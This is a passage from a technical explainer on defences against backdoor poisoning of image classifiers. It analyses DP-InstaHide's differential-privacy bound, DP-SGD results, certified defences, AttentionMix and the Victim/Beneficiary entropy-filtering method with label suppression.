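The results for mixup and CutMix come from experiments with particular attacks, so a new trigger might still survive the mixing. In their 2021 study, Borgnia and colleagues also proposed DP-InstaHide, which averages several training images and adds random noise. They proved a limit on what an attacker can achieve with a given number of poisoned images, whatever the trigger looks like. At the noise levels they tested, however, the limit is too loose to rule out a successful attack with even one poisoned image.

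### How DP-InstaHide works

To make one training image, the defender draws k different images at random and computes:

z = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_k)/k + η

Here η is Laplacian noise, a separate random number for each pixel value. The average magnitude of these numbers is σ, the noise scale, and larger magnitudes are exponentially rarer. The defender averages the k labels in the same way but adds no noise to them.

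With mixup's usual random weights, one image can make up nearly the whole mixture, and a guarantee has to cover that worst case. *NeuroMixGDP* (2022), a paper on publishing private data, notes that equal weights reduce the largest possible influence of one image to 1/k, the minimum for any weighted average of k images.

The noise is as necessary as the mixing. DP-InstaHide is named after InstaHide, an earlier scheme that tried to hide private images by mixing them and multiplying the result by a random mask. *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (2020) broke InstaHide for mixtures of six images and found that mixing more images made the originals easier to reconstruct.

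### Differential privacy as a limit on poisoning

The proof uses differential privacy, a standard that researchers devised to protect people whose records are in a data set. A randomised procedure meets this standard if adding, removing or changing one record barely changes the probability of any result. Someone who sees the result then cannot tell whether a particular record was in the data. Formally, a procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set U of possible results:

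P[M(D) ∈ U] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ U] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, one record can raise the probability of a result by at most 11%, while with ε = 10 it can multiply that probability by up to about 22,000. The term δ allows for rare failures and is zero in DP-InstaHide.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proved that the same property limits poisoning. Suppose the result in question is that the trained network assigns a certain triggered image to the target label. One poisoned training image can multiply the probability of this by at most e^ε, a second by another e^ε, and m of them by e^(mε). The probability that the attack fails can shrink by at most the same factor. Let p be the rate at which networks trained on clean data assign triggered images to the target label. With m poisoned images, the expected attack success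 rate cannot exceed either of these values:

p · e^(mε)

1 − (1 − p) · e^(−mε)

The trigger's appearance matters only through its effect on p, which stays low unless the trigger alone fools a clean network. The table uses p = 0.7%, roughly the rate for a clean CIFAR-10 network. It compares 75 poisoned images, enough for Turner and colleagues' patch attack to work, with 5,000, a poisoning rate of 10%.

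| m × ε | ε for 75 poisoned images | ε for 5,000 poisoned images | Highest possible attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013 | 0.0002 | 1.9% |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.0006 | 14% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.001 | 99.3% |

At a 10% poisoning rate, then, ε has to be near 1/5,000. At five times that value the bound rules out almost nothing.

### The theorem and its k-fold gain

Suppose the defender makes T mixtures of k images each from a training set of n images. Borgnia and colleagues proved that the result is differentially private with:

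ε = T · max{A, B} ≤ T/(kσ)

A = log(1 − k/n + (k/n) · e^(1/(kσ)))

B = log(n / (n − k + k · e^(−1/(kσ))))

The proof compares how likely a given noisy mixture is with and without one image in the training set. A random group of k images leaves that image out with probability 1 − k/n, and then its presence in the training set makes no difference. The group includes it with probability k/n. Swapping it for another image then shifts the average by at most 1/k, because each image has a weight of 1/k and the theorem assumes that no two images are more than a distance of 1 apart. Under Laplacian noise of scale σ, a shift of 1/k changes the probability by a factor of at most e^(1/(kσ)). Averaging the two cases gives the expression inside A, and B covers changes in the opposite direction. Over T mixtures the factors multiply, so their logarithms add, which is why T appears in front.

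The simpler bound is T/σ with noise alone, where k is 1, and T/(kσ) with k-way mixing. In this sense, mixing makes the guarantee at least k times stronger.

Whether mixing improves the guarantee depends on what it is compared with. In a mixture of k images, each image contributes only 1/k, but it also appears in k times as many mixtures. If the defender makes as many mixtures as there are images, these effects offset each other enough that the exact formula never gives an ε below 1/σ, however large k is. Borgnia and colleagues give 1/σ as the ε for adding noise to each image separately, so by their formula mixing does not improve on that method. Mixing does help a defender who keeps drawing images at random, since some images then appear repeatedly. In that case, at σ = 32/255, the exact ε falls from about 2,800 with single images to 14 with eight-way mixtures, but it cannot fall below 1/σ,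 or about 8.

Mixing causes a similar difficulty in DP-SGD, the usual way to train a network with differential privacy. DP-SGD caps each training example's contribution to a weight update, then adds noise to the total. Bao, Pittaluga and colleagues (2023), in *DP-Mix*, point out that with mixup an image can affect two of these capped contributions, so the noise must double. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, their network reached 72.5% accuracy without mixup and 50.1% with it. They avoided the extra noise by mixing only altered copies of the same image. This helps accuracy but, like cropping, leaves a poisoned image's label at full weight.

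### How far the guarantee reaches

Borgnia and colleagues plotted ε for CIFAR-10 with 50,000 mixtures, up to eight images per mixture and noise scales from 4/255 to 32/255. By their formula, ε ranges from about 2.6 million with the faintest noise and no mixing to 14 with the heaviest noise and eight-way mixing. Even at 14, the bound allows one poisoned image to multiply the attack's probability of success by more than 800,000, so it does not rule out near-certain success.

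Adding more noise would not be a practical remedy. Since ε cannot fall below 1/σ in this setting, reaching 1/5,000 would require a noise scale σ of at least 5,000, about 40,000 times the largest tested. Even within the tested range, the share of clean validation images that the networks misclassified rose from roughly 10% to 30% as the noise increased.

The value of 14 also depends on a condition that the experiments do not appear to meet. The distance between two images, found by adding up the differences in all their pixel values, must be at most 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values. If each runs from 0 to 1, a black image and a white one are 3,072 apart, and the four-pixel BadNets square can change an image by as much as 12. Scaling down the pixel values to satisfy the condition would make noise of 32/255 hundreds of times larger than a pixel's whole range, and no network could learn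 much from such images. The experiments therefore presumably used the ordinary pixel scale, where the maximum distance of 3,072 gives an ε of about 150 million.

Longer training can also increase ε. The 50,000 mixtures are enough for one pass through the data, but the networks in the noise experiments trained for 40 epochs. If each epoch used fresh mixtures, as mixup normally does, ε would be 40 times larger. A defender could avoid this by reusing one set of mixtures, but the training data would be less varied.

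Finally, the noise protects only the images. A full guarantee would need to cover false labels too.

### Protection beyond the bound

Real attacks often achieve much less than the bound allows, because differential privacy covers the worst case. Ma and colleagues saw this gap in their experiments. Borgnia and colleagues report that their theory predicted the success of mixup with noise "surprisingly well". But every ε they plotted is too large for the bound to exclude a successful attack, so the theory can only have matched the trend.

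Their tests with noise also covered only one attack, gradient matching, which has no trigger. It makes small changes to 1% of the training images so that the network misclassifies one picture chosen in advance. All their backdoor tests, with patches, hidden triggers and label-consistent poisoning, used mixup or CutMix without noise. Without noise the theorem gives no finite ε, so it cannot explain CutMix's success against patches.

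A demonstration for ART, an open-source toolkit of attacks and defences, tested mixing plus noise against a backdoor. The training data were 11,194 handwritten digits, a third of them poisoned by adding a small pattern and changing the label to the next digit. Two-way mixup with a noise scale of 0.3 cut the attack success rate from 95.76% to 33.73%, and accuracy on clean digits fell from 97.32% to 94.08%. This was a single run on an easy data set, and it did not test mixing and noise separately.

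The evidence for DP-SGD is better. In *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) put a patch on images from one CIFAR-10 class and labelled them as another. With 500 images poisoned, a tenth of the class, DP-SGD at ε = 2 held attack success to 1% or less. Accuracy was 88.67%, compared with 91.24% for an undefended network. Here m × ε is 1,000, far beyond the point where the bound becomes useless. The task was easier than ordinary training because the network had already learned features from ImageNet and only its final layers needed training. Poisoning more of the class made the attack more successful.

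*Amulet* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a three-billion-parameter language model. At ε = 1, DP-SGD suppressed a backdoor planted with 67 records while lowering accuracy by less than eight percentage points, but the protection weakened as the number of poisoned records grew.

### Poisoning rates covered by later certificates

Newer methods give usable guarantees, but only against very few poisoned images or very faint triggers. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) includes a voting defence that splits CIFAR-10 into 100 parts and trains a separate network on each. Each poisoned image lands in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. That vote can move from the winning label to the runner-up, so even a unanimous result is safe against at most 49 poisoned images, just under 0.1% of the training set. That is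 fewer than the 75 that sufficed for the patch attack, and the networks seldom all agree. The guarantee also holds only if the trigger's change to the test image stays within a set limit.

*RPP* (2026), which introduces a certified detector of poisoned samples, tested an older certified method called RAB at a higher poisoning rate of 2%. The trigger's size, measured as the square root of the summed squares of its pixel changes, was 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing a single pixel by 15 brightness steps out of 255 in all three colours exceeds that. The BadNets square would far exceed 0.1, as would Blend's cartoon, whose faint changes add up over all the pixels.

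## AttentionMix: choosing the region to mix from the network's attention

CutMix places its box at random and DP-InstaHide adds noise to every pixel, regardless of what the image shows. In AttentionMix, Zhu and colleagues instead use a network's internal responses to find the part of an image that affects the network most, then blend that part with the same area of another image. They expect that part of a poisoned image to contain the trigger.

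AttentionMix offers no guarantee, so it is supported only by experiments and by this argument about where a network responds. The argument has gaps, because a network responds to a trigger only once it has begun to learn it, and some triggers have no particular location. The blending formula also barely fades a trigger that sits where other pictures have only background.

### Attention maps

An image classifier such as ResNet-18 passes a picture through a series of layers. Each layer produces a stack of grids called feature maps, one for each feature the layer has learned to detect. A large number in one cell means the network responded strongly to that feature in that part of the picture. The grids get coarser in later layers, and ResNet-18 ends with 512 of them, each only a few cells wide.

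An attention map condenses this stack into a single grid. AttentionMix takes its formula from Neural Attention Distillation, the repair method of Li and colleagues:

A′ = |F₁|² + |F₂|² + … + |F_c|²

Here F₁ to F_c are the c final feature maps, and the formula squares and adds them cell by cell.

Li and colleagues also considered adding the absolute values without squaring them. Squaring favours cells where a few features respond very strongly. Suppose a layer has four features. In one cell, all four respond with a strength of 3, while in another, one responds with a strength of 12 and the rest not at all. The plain sums are both 12, but the sums of squares are 36 and 144. Li and colleagues expected squaring to widen the gap between neurons that serve the backdoor and ordinary ones.

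They recommend judging defences with attention maps because the maps highlight the regions involved in a backdoor. However, the networks in their experiments had backdoors before the defence began. AttentionMix uses the same kind of map during training to try to prevent a backdoor from forming.

### Pasting the region whole

Walawalkar, Shen and colleagues (2020) used attention to guide image mixing in *Attentive CutMix* before anyone used it against backdoors. They wanted more accurate classifiers, and objected that CutMix's random box may cut background from one image and paste it onto the background of another, so that the mixed label credits a class that the mixed image does not show.

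Attentive CutMix chooses the region to paste using a separate pretrained network, such as ResNet-50. For a 224×224-pixel image, this network's final feature map is a 7×7 grid, and each cell corresponds to a square of 32×32 pixels. The method selects the six cells with the strongest response and pastes the corresponding squares onto another image, in the same positions and without blending. The donor image's label gets a weight of 6/49, or about 12%, and the recipient's label gets the rest.

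Walawalkar and colleagues tried every number of cells from one to 15, and six gave the best average accuracy. They suggest that fewer cells hide too little of the object in the recipient image and more cells hide too much. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 84.67% without mixing, 87.92% with CutMix, 88.52% with mixup and 88.94% with Attentive CutMix. All four results are well below the 94% that Zhu and colleagues reached with ordinary crops and flips, so the small advantage over mixup may not carry over to better-trained networks. More recent attention-based methods adapt the attention map to the task before choosing a region, but they are still designed to improve accuracy.

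Zhu and colleagues saw that pasting can copy a backdoor trigger into a clean image. For example, the donor might be a poisoned picture of a frog, labelled "airplane", and the recipient a clean picture of a ship. If one of the six cells contains the trigger, pasting copies it intact into the ship picture. AttentionMix avoids this by blending the region with the other image, so the trigger never appears there at full strength.

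The mixed image contains the intact trigger, but its label is 88% "ship" and only 12% "airplane", so training on it discourages the network from treating the trigger as a sign of an airplane. Attentive CutMix has a more serious weakness when the poisoned frog is the recipient. The mixed image then keeps 88% of the airplane label, and it also keeps the trigger unless the pasted squares happen to cover it. The squares seldom reach the trigger's corner, because they cover only 12% of the picture and usually show the donor's object.

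Attentive CutMix in its original form is also unlikely to select the trigger. Its second network would respond strongly to a small square in the corner only if it had learned the backdoor, and a network trained on clean pictures would not have learned it.

### From attention map to mixed image

AttentionMix computes an attention map for each of two training images, x₁ and x₂. It enlarges each map to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills in values smoothly between the centres of the cells. It then rescales the values so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. The resulting maps are A₁ and A₂.

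The rescaling discards the absolute strength of the response. If the values in a map run only from 90 to 100, a pixel at 92 is rescaled to 0.2, and the map looks as varied as one whose values run from 0 to 100. Every image therefore has a region that appears to stand out, even if nothing in the image is unusual.

Next, the method makes a mask M₁ from the first image's map, A₁. It does not make a separate mask for the second image. M₁ is 1 wherever A₁ is at least a threshold, and 0 elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues set this threshold to 0.1 in all their main experiments.

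Two numbers then measure how much the masked region matters to each image:

w₁ = sum(M₁ ⊙ A₁) / sum(A₁)

w₂ = sum(M₁ ⊙ A₂) / sum(A₂)

The first, w₁, is the share of the first image's attention inside the mask. It is usually high because the mask covers that image's strongest responses. The second, w₂, is the share of the second image's attention in the same area, and can be anything from 0 to 1. In the conference version, Zhu and colleagues print the formula for w₁ with the mask's area, sum(M₁), in the numerator. This must be a mistake, since it would allow shares above 1 and negative label weights.

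Outside the mask, the first image stays as it is. Inside the mask, the method blends the two images in proportion to these shares:

x̃ = (1 − M₁) ⊙ x₁ + λ₂·(M₁ ⊙ x₁) + λ₃·(M₁ ⊙ x₂)

λ₂ = w₁/(w₁ + w₂)

λ₃ = w₂/(w₁ + w₂)

The coefficients λ₂ and λ₃ are the opacities of the two images inside the mask, and they add up to 1. Mixup and CutMix use a random coefficient, but this formula has none. The attention maps of a given pair of images fully determine their mixture.

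The new label combines the two original labels y₁ and y₂:

ỹ = (1 − w₁)·y₁ + w₁·(λ₂·y₁ + λ₃·y₂)

The unmasked part of the first image accounts for 1 − w₁ of its attention, and all of that weight goes to the first label. The two labels share the remaining w₁ in the same proportions as the images are mixed inside the mask. CutMix and Attentive CutMix instead set label weights by area alone, so a square of empty sky counts as much as a square containing a dog's face.

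### How far the label can shift

Suppose the mask contains 80% of the first image's attention but only 20% of the second's, as might happen if the second image has only background there. Then λ₂ = 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8, so a trigger inside the mask keeps 80% of its opacity, and the first label gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84 of the weight. If the mask instead contains 80% of both images' attention, the trigger keeps 50% of its opacity, and the first label gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 of the weight.

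In general, the second label receives w₁·λ₃, and the first receives the rest:

weight of the first label = 1 − w₁·w₂/(w₁ + w₂)

This weight never falls below one half. The fraction w₁·w₂/(w₁ + w₂) equals 1/(1/w₁ + 1/w₂). Neither share can exceed 1, so 1/w₁ and 1/w₂ are each at least 1, and the fraction is at most 1/2. It reaches 1/2 only when all the attention of both images lies inside the mask.

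The table compares these cases with an example from Zhu and colleagues, who mixed an image of a cat with one of a dog. They give the label as 0.61 cat and 0.39 dog, with 0.13 of the cat's weight coming from outside the mask. From these numbers, w₁ must be 0.87 and w₂ about 0.71.

| Case | w₁ | w₂ | Opacity of first image inside mask | Weight of first label | Weight of second label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
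| Second image has mostly background there | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% | 84% | 16% |
| Both images have their objects there | 0.80 | 0.80 | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Cat and dog | 0.87 | 0.71 | 55% | 61% | 39% |
| Mask contains all attention in both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When a poisoned image comes first and its trigger lies inside the mask, the target label's weight is always at least as high as the trigger's opacity. In the second row, the trigger has 50% opacity and the target label has 60% of the weight. mixup reduces both by the same factor, and even that did not break the link between them when every image of the target class carried a patch. By this measure, AttentionMix disrupts a poisoned image slightly less than an equally strong mixup would. "Airplane" also has the highest weight in the label, or ties for it, however the images are paired.

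AttentionMix can separate the trigger from its label more effectively when the poisoned image comes second. The mask then follows the clean image's attention and may miss the corner with the trigger. If it does, and both shares are 0.8, the mixture has 40% of the target label but no trigger, so the network cannot use the trigger to predict that part of the label. CutMix produces similar images when its box takes a trigger-free piece of a poisoned image.

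But this benefit shrinks if the map responds to the trigger as intended. Most of the poisoned image's attention is then in the corner, outside the clean image's mask. If w₁ is 0.8 and w₂ is 0.05, the target label gets only about 5% of the weight.

### Whether the map highlights the trigger

Zhu and colleagues argue that a poisoned network's strongest response to a poisoned image is likely to be at the trigger, so blending that region should damage the trigger. On clean images, they expect the blending to stop the network from relying too heavily on one part of an object, much as CutMix does.

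AttentionMix is part of a defence that uses two networks. The Victim network learns the trigger and filters out suspicious images, and the Beneficiary network trains on the remaining images and is meant to stay clean. Zhu and colleagues do not specify which network supplies the attention maps, and the argument for using them differs between the two.

If the maps come from the Beneficiary network, the argument is partly circular. At the start of training the network's weights are random, so its responses have no connection to the trigger. If training then goes well, it learns to respond to frogs and airplanes, and the maps highlight those. The trigger starts to stand out only when a backdoor begins to form. AttentionMix might then limit the backdoor by fading the trigger more as the network relies on it more, but it could not do this before the backdoor had started to form.

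The Victim network fits the argument better, because it has already begun to learn the trigger when the Beneficiary network starts training. On CIFAR-10, it starts three epochs earlier. However, AttentionMix mostly has to deal with poisoned images that the Victim network failed to filter out. The filter removes images that the Victim network classifies confidently, so the poisoned images that get through are those it is unsure about. Its response to the trigger in those images may well be weaker or more diffuse than usual, which would make the maps least reliable on the images that matter most. This weakness is plausible but not certain, because a network can respond strongly to a trigger and still be unsure of the answer.

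Whole-image triggers create a different problem because no single region contains them. Nguyen and Tran designed WaNet's trigger to cover the whole image because earlier defences assumed that a trigger was a patch. If AttentionMix highlights the object in a warped image, it blends the warp there and leaves it at full strength everywhere else.

Suppose the trigger is a faint overlay such as Blend's cartoon, and the mask covers half of the image's area and contains 80% of the attention in both images. If the poisoned image comes first, the cartoon keeps its full strength in one half of the picture and 50% of it in the other, an average of 75%, while the target label keeps 60%. If the poisoned image comes second, the mixture has 25% of the cartoon and 40% of the target label. Unlike in mixup, the strength of the trigger does not exactly match the weight of the label. This mismatch, which does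 not depend on the attention finding the trigger, might make the cartoon a slightly less reliable predictor of the target label.

Some experimental evidence also fits poorly with an explanation based on location. In one test, adding AttentionMix to the filter weakened WaNet more than Dynamic, although Dynamic has a local trigger that a map could in principle highlight. The comparison is imperfect because the filter may have let through different numbers of poisoned images in the two attacks. Dynamic's heat maps also spread across the picture, despite its small trigger. Still, AttentionMix evidently helps against triggers that it cannot locate.

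### A precisely located trigger barely fades

BadNets should be the easiest case for AttentionMix, since its trigger is a small square in a fixed corner. What happens to the trigger depends on the size of the final feature map, which Zhu and colleagues do not give. The version of ResNet-18 that researchers usually train on CIFAR-10 reduces a 32-by-32-pixel image to a four-by-four grid. Each cell corresponds to eight by eight pixels, and the two-by-two trigger occupies four of its 64 pixels.

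Suppose the map works perfectly, so that the corner cell has all the attention and the other 15 cells have none. Enlarging the map spreads this attention smoothly into the neighbouring cells. With a threshold of 0.1, the mask covers about 115 of the 1,024 pixels (11% of the image). It contains 98% of the attention, and the whole trigger lies well inside it.

The amount of blending now depends on the other image. If the network's attention to that image were spread evenly, 11% of it would fall inside the mask (w₂ = 0.11). The trigger would then keep 0.98/(0.98 + 0.11), or about 90%, of its opacity, and the target label would keep the same share of its weight. Most pictures have their object near the middle and little of interest in the corner, so w₂ would usually be below 11%. At 5%, the trigger would keep about 95% of its opacity and the label about 95% of its weight.

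When the attention map identifies the trigger exactly, AttentionMix leaves the poisoned image almost unchanged because of the weighting by w₂. Zhu and colleagues introduced this weighting to keep one image's background from obscuring the other image's object, but it also preserves a corner trigger, because the trigger lies over the other image's background too. This result follows from the published equations and an assumed grid size, and nobody appears to have tested it directly. A finer grid would make the mask smaller and the fading weaker.

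A simple fix would be to replace the masked region completely or blend it at a fixed 50%. A precisely located trigger would then vanish or fade by half, regardless of the other image. But this would also paste more background over the objects in clean images and would probably reduce accuracy somewhat.

The trigger fades substantially only when the mask also contains much of the network's attention on the second image. This happens if the trigger is near the middle of the picture, where the second image's object is likely to be, or if the mask is large.

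### A low threshold and a large mask

The mask may well be large in practice. The threshold is 0.1 and the feature maps are squared, so if a map's weakest value is near zero, a cell passes when its features respond at least about a third as strongly as those in the strongest cell (0.32² is about 0.1). Without squaring, a tenth would be enough. In a four-by-four grid, where each cell takes in information from much of the picture, many cells could reach a third of the maximum. Interpolation then extends the mask beyond the cells that pass.

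If the mask covers the whole image, w₁ and w₂ both equal 1, so AttentionMix averages the two images equally and gives each label half of the weight, exactly as mixup does at λ = 0.5. A mask that covers most of the image gives a similar result. This is an inference from the formulas, since Zhu and colleagues do not report the size of their masks. In their cat and dog example, one mask contains 87% of one animal's attention and 71% of the other's. These shares are consistent with a large mask, but a smaller one could produce similar shares if both animals are in the middle of their pictures.

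Equal mixing would still differ from ordinary mixup. When mixup draws λ evenly between 0 and 1, one of the images keeps at least 80% of the weight in 40% of draws, which leaves any trigger in that image nearly intact. AttentionMix with large masks would fade the trigger to around half strength almost every time and obscure it with detail from another image. Any advantage over mixup might therefore come from consistently strong mixing rather than from attention. Zhu and colleagues compared AttentionMix with mixup, CutMix and Attentive CutMix. Separating the two explanations would also require a test against mixup fixed at λ = 0.5. Random masks of the same size as the attention masks would be another good comparison.

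The closest available evidence is an experiment in which Zhu and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5, which shrinks the mask, on CIFAR-10 and the 12-class subset of ImageNet. The attack success rate fluctuated only slightly. Benign accuracy on CIFAR-10 began to fall at a threshold of 0.2 under BadNets and 0.3 under Blend, but the threshold made little difference on the ImageNet subset.

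The attack success rate may have stayed stable because of other parts of the defence, rather than because the size of the region hardly matters for security. The experiment used the complete defence, which also filters the training data and later replaces suspicious labels. Those steps may suppress BadNets and Blend regardless of the mask, especially as the filter catches most of their poisoned images before any mixing. The experiment is therefore more informative about accuracy than about how AttentionMix affects triggers.

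Zhu and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the small size of CIFAR-10 images. They argue that a high threshold shrinks the mask to a few clustered pixels or even separate ones. Those pixels add a share of the second image's label but show nothing recognisable from its class, so the label becomes partly noise. The Beneficiary network therefore learns less well and makes more mistakes when it later relabels the images that the filter removed.

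Under these formulas, the mismatch can be large. If the attention in both images peaks in the same cell near the middle of a four-by-four grid, a threshold of 0.5 gives a mask that covers about 52 pixels, or 5% of the picture, and contains roughly half of each image's attention. The second image appears only in this patch, at 50% opacity, so a person would see one animal with a smudge on it, yet the second image's label receives about a quarter of the weight.

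In a 224-pixel image with a seven-by-seven grid, the same situation gives a mask of about 680 pixels, about two-thirds as many as in an entire CIFAR-10 image. That is enough to show a dog's eye or the edge of a wing, so the second label has some visible support. This would explain why the threshold matters so little on the ImageNet subset.

The masks of only a few pixels in this explanation should be rare with a four-by-four grid, because even a single active cell produces a smooth region of 50 to 60 pixels at a threshold of 0.5. Either Zhu and colleagues used a finer feature map than the usual ResNet-18 provides, or they overstated how small the masks become. A finer map could place the mask more accurately around a small trigger, but if the trigger is in a corner, this would also reduce w₂ and leave the trigger closer to full strength.

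## Filtering suspicious images and softening their labels

On its own, AttentionMix would probably be a poor defence for a training set with 5,000 poisoned images. It hardly fades a trigger that it locates exactly, and when a poisoned image comes first in a pair, the target label keeps at least half of the weight. Zhu and colleagues use it only to limit the harm from poisoned images that a filter misses.

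The full training method, The Victim and The Beneficiary, trains two ResNet-18 networks in three stages. First, the Victim network learns the trigger and becomes a detector of poisoned images. Next, the Beneficiary network trains with AttentionMix on the images that the detector accepts. Finally, the method brings back the rejected images with new labels and weakens any label that the Victim network also predicts. The defender then discards the Victim network and uses the Beneficiary network.

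### Entropy as a sign of poisoning

A classifier gives a probability for each class. Entropy measures how widely it spreads those probabilities:

e = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_K log p_K)

Here p₁ to p_K are the probabilities for the K classes. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability. With ten classes, it reaches its maximum, 2.30, when each class has 10%. If "airplane" has 98% and the other nine classes share the rest equally, the entropy is 0.14.

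Networks learn triggers early, so after a few epochs a network makes confident predictions for most poisoned images and uncertain ones for most clean images. The filter computes the entropy of the network's prediction for every training image, then rescales the values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It treats images as suspicious if their rescaled entropy is below 0.2 on CIFAR-10 or 0.4 on the 12-class ImageNet subset, and treats the rest as credible. If the original values span the whole possible range, these thresholds correspond to a probability for the leading class of about 92% on CIFAR-10 and about 80% on the ImageNet subset, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the other classes.

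Training loss depends on an image's label, but entropy does not. If a network confidently recognises a frog that an attacker has labelled "airplane", the loss is high but the entropy is low. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* sets aside a fixed share of the images with the lowest loss, and Zhu and colleagues object that a defender who does not know the poisoning rate cannot choose that share well. *DLP* (2024) uses entropy but still removes a fixed share. It treats the images with the lowest entropy as poisoned and those with the highest entropy in each class as clean. If the defender removes 5% of the images and the attacker has poisoned 10%, at least half of the poisoned images remain in the training set, whereas a threshold can remove more images when more are poisoned.

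Ignoring the label also helps against clean-label attacks, which, as Abbasi and colleagues note, get past simple label checks. An entropy filter only requires that the network learn the trigger quickly.

### Training the Victim network

The Victim network trains on the whole data set for one epoch. After that, it trains only on the images the filter marks as suspicious, with their given labels. The threshold starts at 1, so almost everything counts as suspicious, and falls in equal steps to its final value. This warm-up takes three epochs on CIFAR-10 and six on the ImageNet subset.

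Restricting the training data in this way keeps poisoned and clean images apart. As the Victim network trains on images with a trigger, it becomes more confident about other images with the same trigger. The entropy of those not yet marked as suspicious falls below the threshold, and they join the suspicious set. Clean images have less in common, so training on some of them lowers the entropy of the others more slowly. The process should work less well against attacks such as Dynamic, whose trigger differs from image to image, or WaNet, which adds correctly labelled warped images to the data.

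Zhu and colleagues chose the thresholds by fitting two bell curves to the entropy values, one for suspicious images (mean μ₁, standard deviation σ₁) and one for credible images (mean μ₂). They trained the Victim network until μ₁ + 3σ₁ was less than μ₂, so that the curves barely overlapped, and then set the threshold at μ₁ + σ₁. In trials with BadNets and Blend, the threshold was about 0.2 after two to three epochs on CIFAR-10 and about 0.4 after five to six epochs on the ImageNet subset. They then used those values against every attack.

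This threshold is set to let some suspicious images through, which leaves more data for the Beneficiary network. About 16% of a bell curve lies more than one standard deviation above its mean, so if 5,000 poisoned images followed the suspicious curve exactly, about 800 would pass the filter at first. That is more than ten times the 75 that were enough for Turner and colleagues' patch attack. The number should fall as the Victim network keeps training, but clean images also drop below the threshold, so waiting longer leaves less data.

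A defender with a new data set cannot tune the threshold on known attacks. Zhu and colleagues therefore also tested an automatic version, which fits the curves during the warm-up and sets the threshold at μ₁ + 0.5σ₁. It kept the attack success rate at or below 2.51% in every test, but benign accuracy was up to three percentage points lower than with the fixed thresholds. They do not refit the curves after the warm-up because the two groups gradually move closer together.

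Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, found that entropy from a single epoch is unreliable for selecting clean images. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned by Blend and selected the 40% with the highest entropy. The number of poisoned images in the selection varied greatly between epochs, and the problem grew worse towards the end of training. Averaging each image's rescaled entropy over many epochs brought the poisoned share of the selection close to zero. Their test does not transfer directly to the Victim network, because their network trained on all the data, which lets clean images catch up with poisoned ones sooner.

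However, their repeat tests of the Victim and Beneficiary method suggest that it is somewhat unstable. The Dynamic attack's success rate averaged 13.85% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 28.85 percentage points. Those figures would fit four runs near 1% and one near 65%. The method also failed against two attacks that the original tests did not include. One was a version of Blend that puts only part of its pattern in each training image. The Victim network may need a more consistent trigger to become confident.

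Low poisoning rates could cause a similar problem. Zhu and colleagues tested rates from 10% to 50% and found that the Victim network learned the trigger better when more images carried it. A smaller share of the poisoned images then went undetected, but at some rates the number missed still rose because there were more of them. They did not test lower rates. With 75 poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and batches of 128, only about one batch in five would contain a trigger, and three epochs might not be enough for the Victim network to learn it.

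### Training the Beneficiary network on what remains

The Beneficiary network starts with random weights and trains for 100 epochs on pairs of credible images mixed by AttentionMix. Every five epochs, the method trains the Victim network for one more epoch on the suspicious images and then refreshes the credible set. The Victim network therefore trains for only about 20 epochs during this stage. Training it more often would shrink the credible set faster.

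After this stage, the defence has little left to do against a simple trigger. But WaNet's backdoor still succeeded on 75.33% of triggered CIFAR-10 test images, so the filter and AttentionMix together had not kept it out of the Beneficiary network. The last 100 epochs therefore have to remove a backdoor as well as recover the accuracy lost by setting images aside.

### Relabelling the suspicious images

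The last stage replaces the suspicious images' labels with pseudo-labels, which are labels predicted by the Beneficiary network. The network classifies several cropped and flipped copies of each image, averages the probabilities and picks the class with the highest average. If the prediction is correct, a poisoned frog image labelled "airplane" is relabelled "frog". Training on that image then teaches the network not to associate the trigger with "airplane".

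If the Beneficiary network has a backdoor, it may relabel the frog "airplane" again. Training on that label would strengthen the backdoor, and the next round of pseudo-labels would be worse. Zhu and colleagues counter this with label suppression, which subtracts the Victim network's probabilities from the label:

y′ = clip(ŷ − v, 0, 1)

Here ŷ is the pseudo-label written as a list, and v is the Victim network's list of probabilities. Clipping replaces any negative number with 0. If the Beneficiary network wrongly relabels a poisoned frog image "airplane" and the Victim network gives "airplane" a probability of 0.98, the label's "airplane" entry falls from 1 to 0.02 and the other entries stay at 0. If the Victim network gives "frog" a probability of only 0.1 for a clean frog image, the "frog" entry in its correct label falls only to 0.9.

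The table adds three other cases. Its probabilities are illustrative.

| Image | Label before suppression | Victim network's probability for that class | Weight left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned frog, wrongly relabelled | airplane | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Poisoned frog, correctly relabelled | frog | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Clean frog that the Victim network does not recognise | frog | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Clean frog that the Victim network has learned | frog | 0.95 | 0.05 |
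| Airplane poisoned by a clean-label attack | airplane | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The suppressed labels no longer add up to 1. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, multiplies each label entry by −log q, where q is the probability the network gives to that class, and adds the results. For the wrongly relabelled frog, the loss is 0.02 × (−log q) for "airplane", which is lowest when the network is certain of "airplane". The picture therefore still trains the network to answer "airplane", but with one-fiftieth of the weight it would have had without suppression.

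The method also multiplies the whole loss on suspicious images by 0.1 for the first 50 epochs of this stage and by 0.5 for the last 50. The lower initial weight is a standard precaution, because early pseudo-labels are the least reliable.

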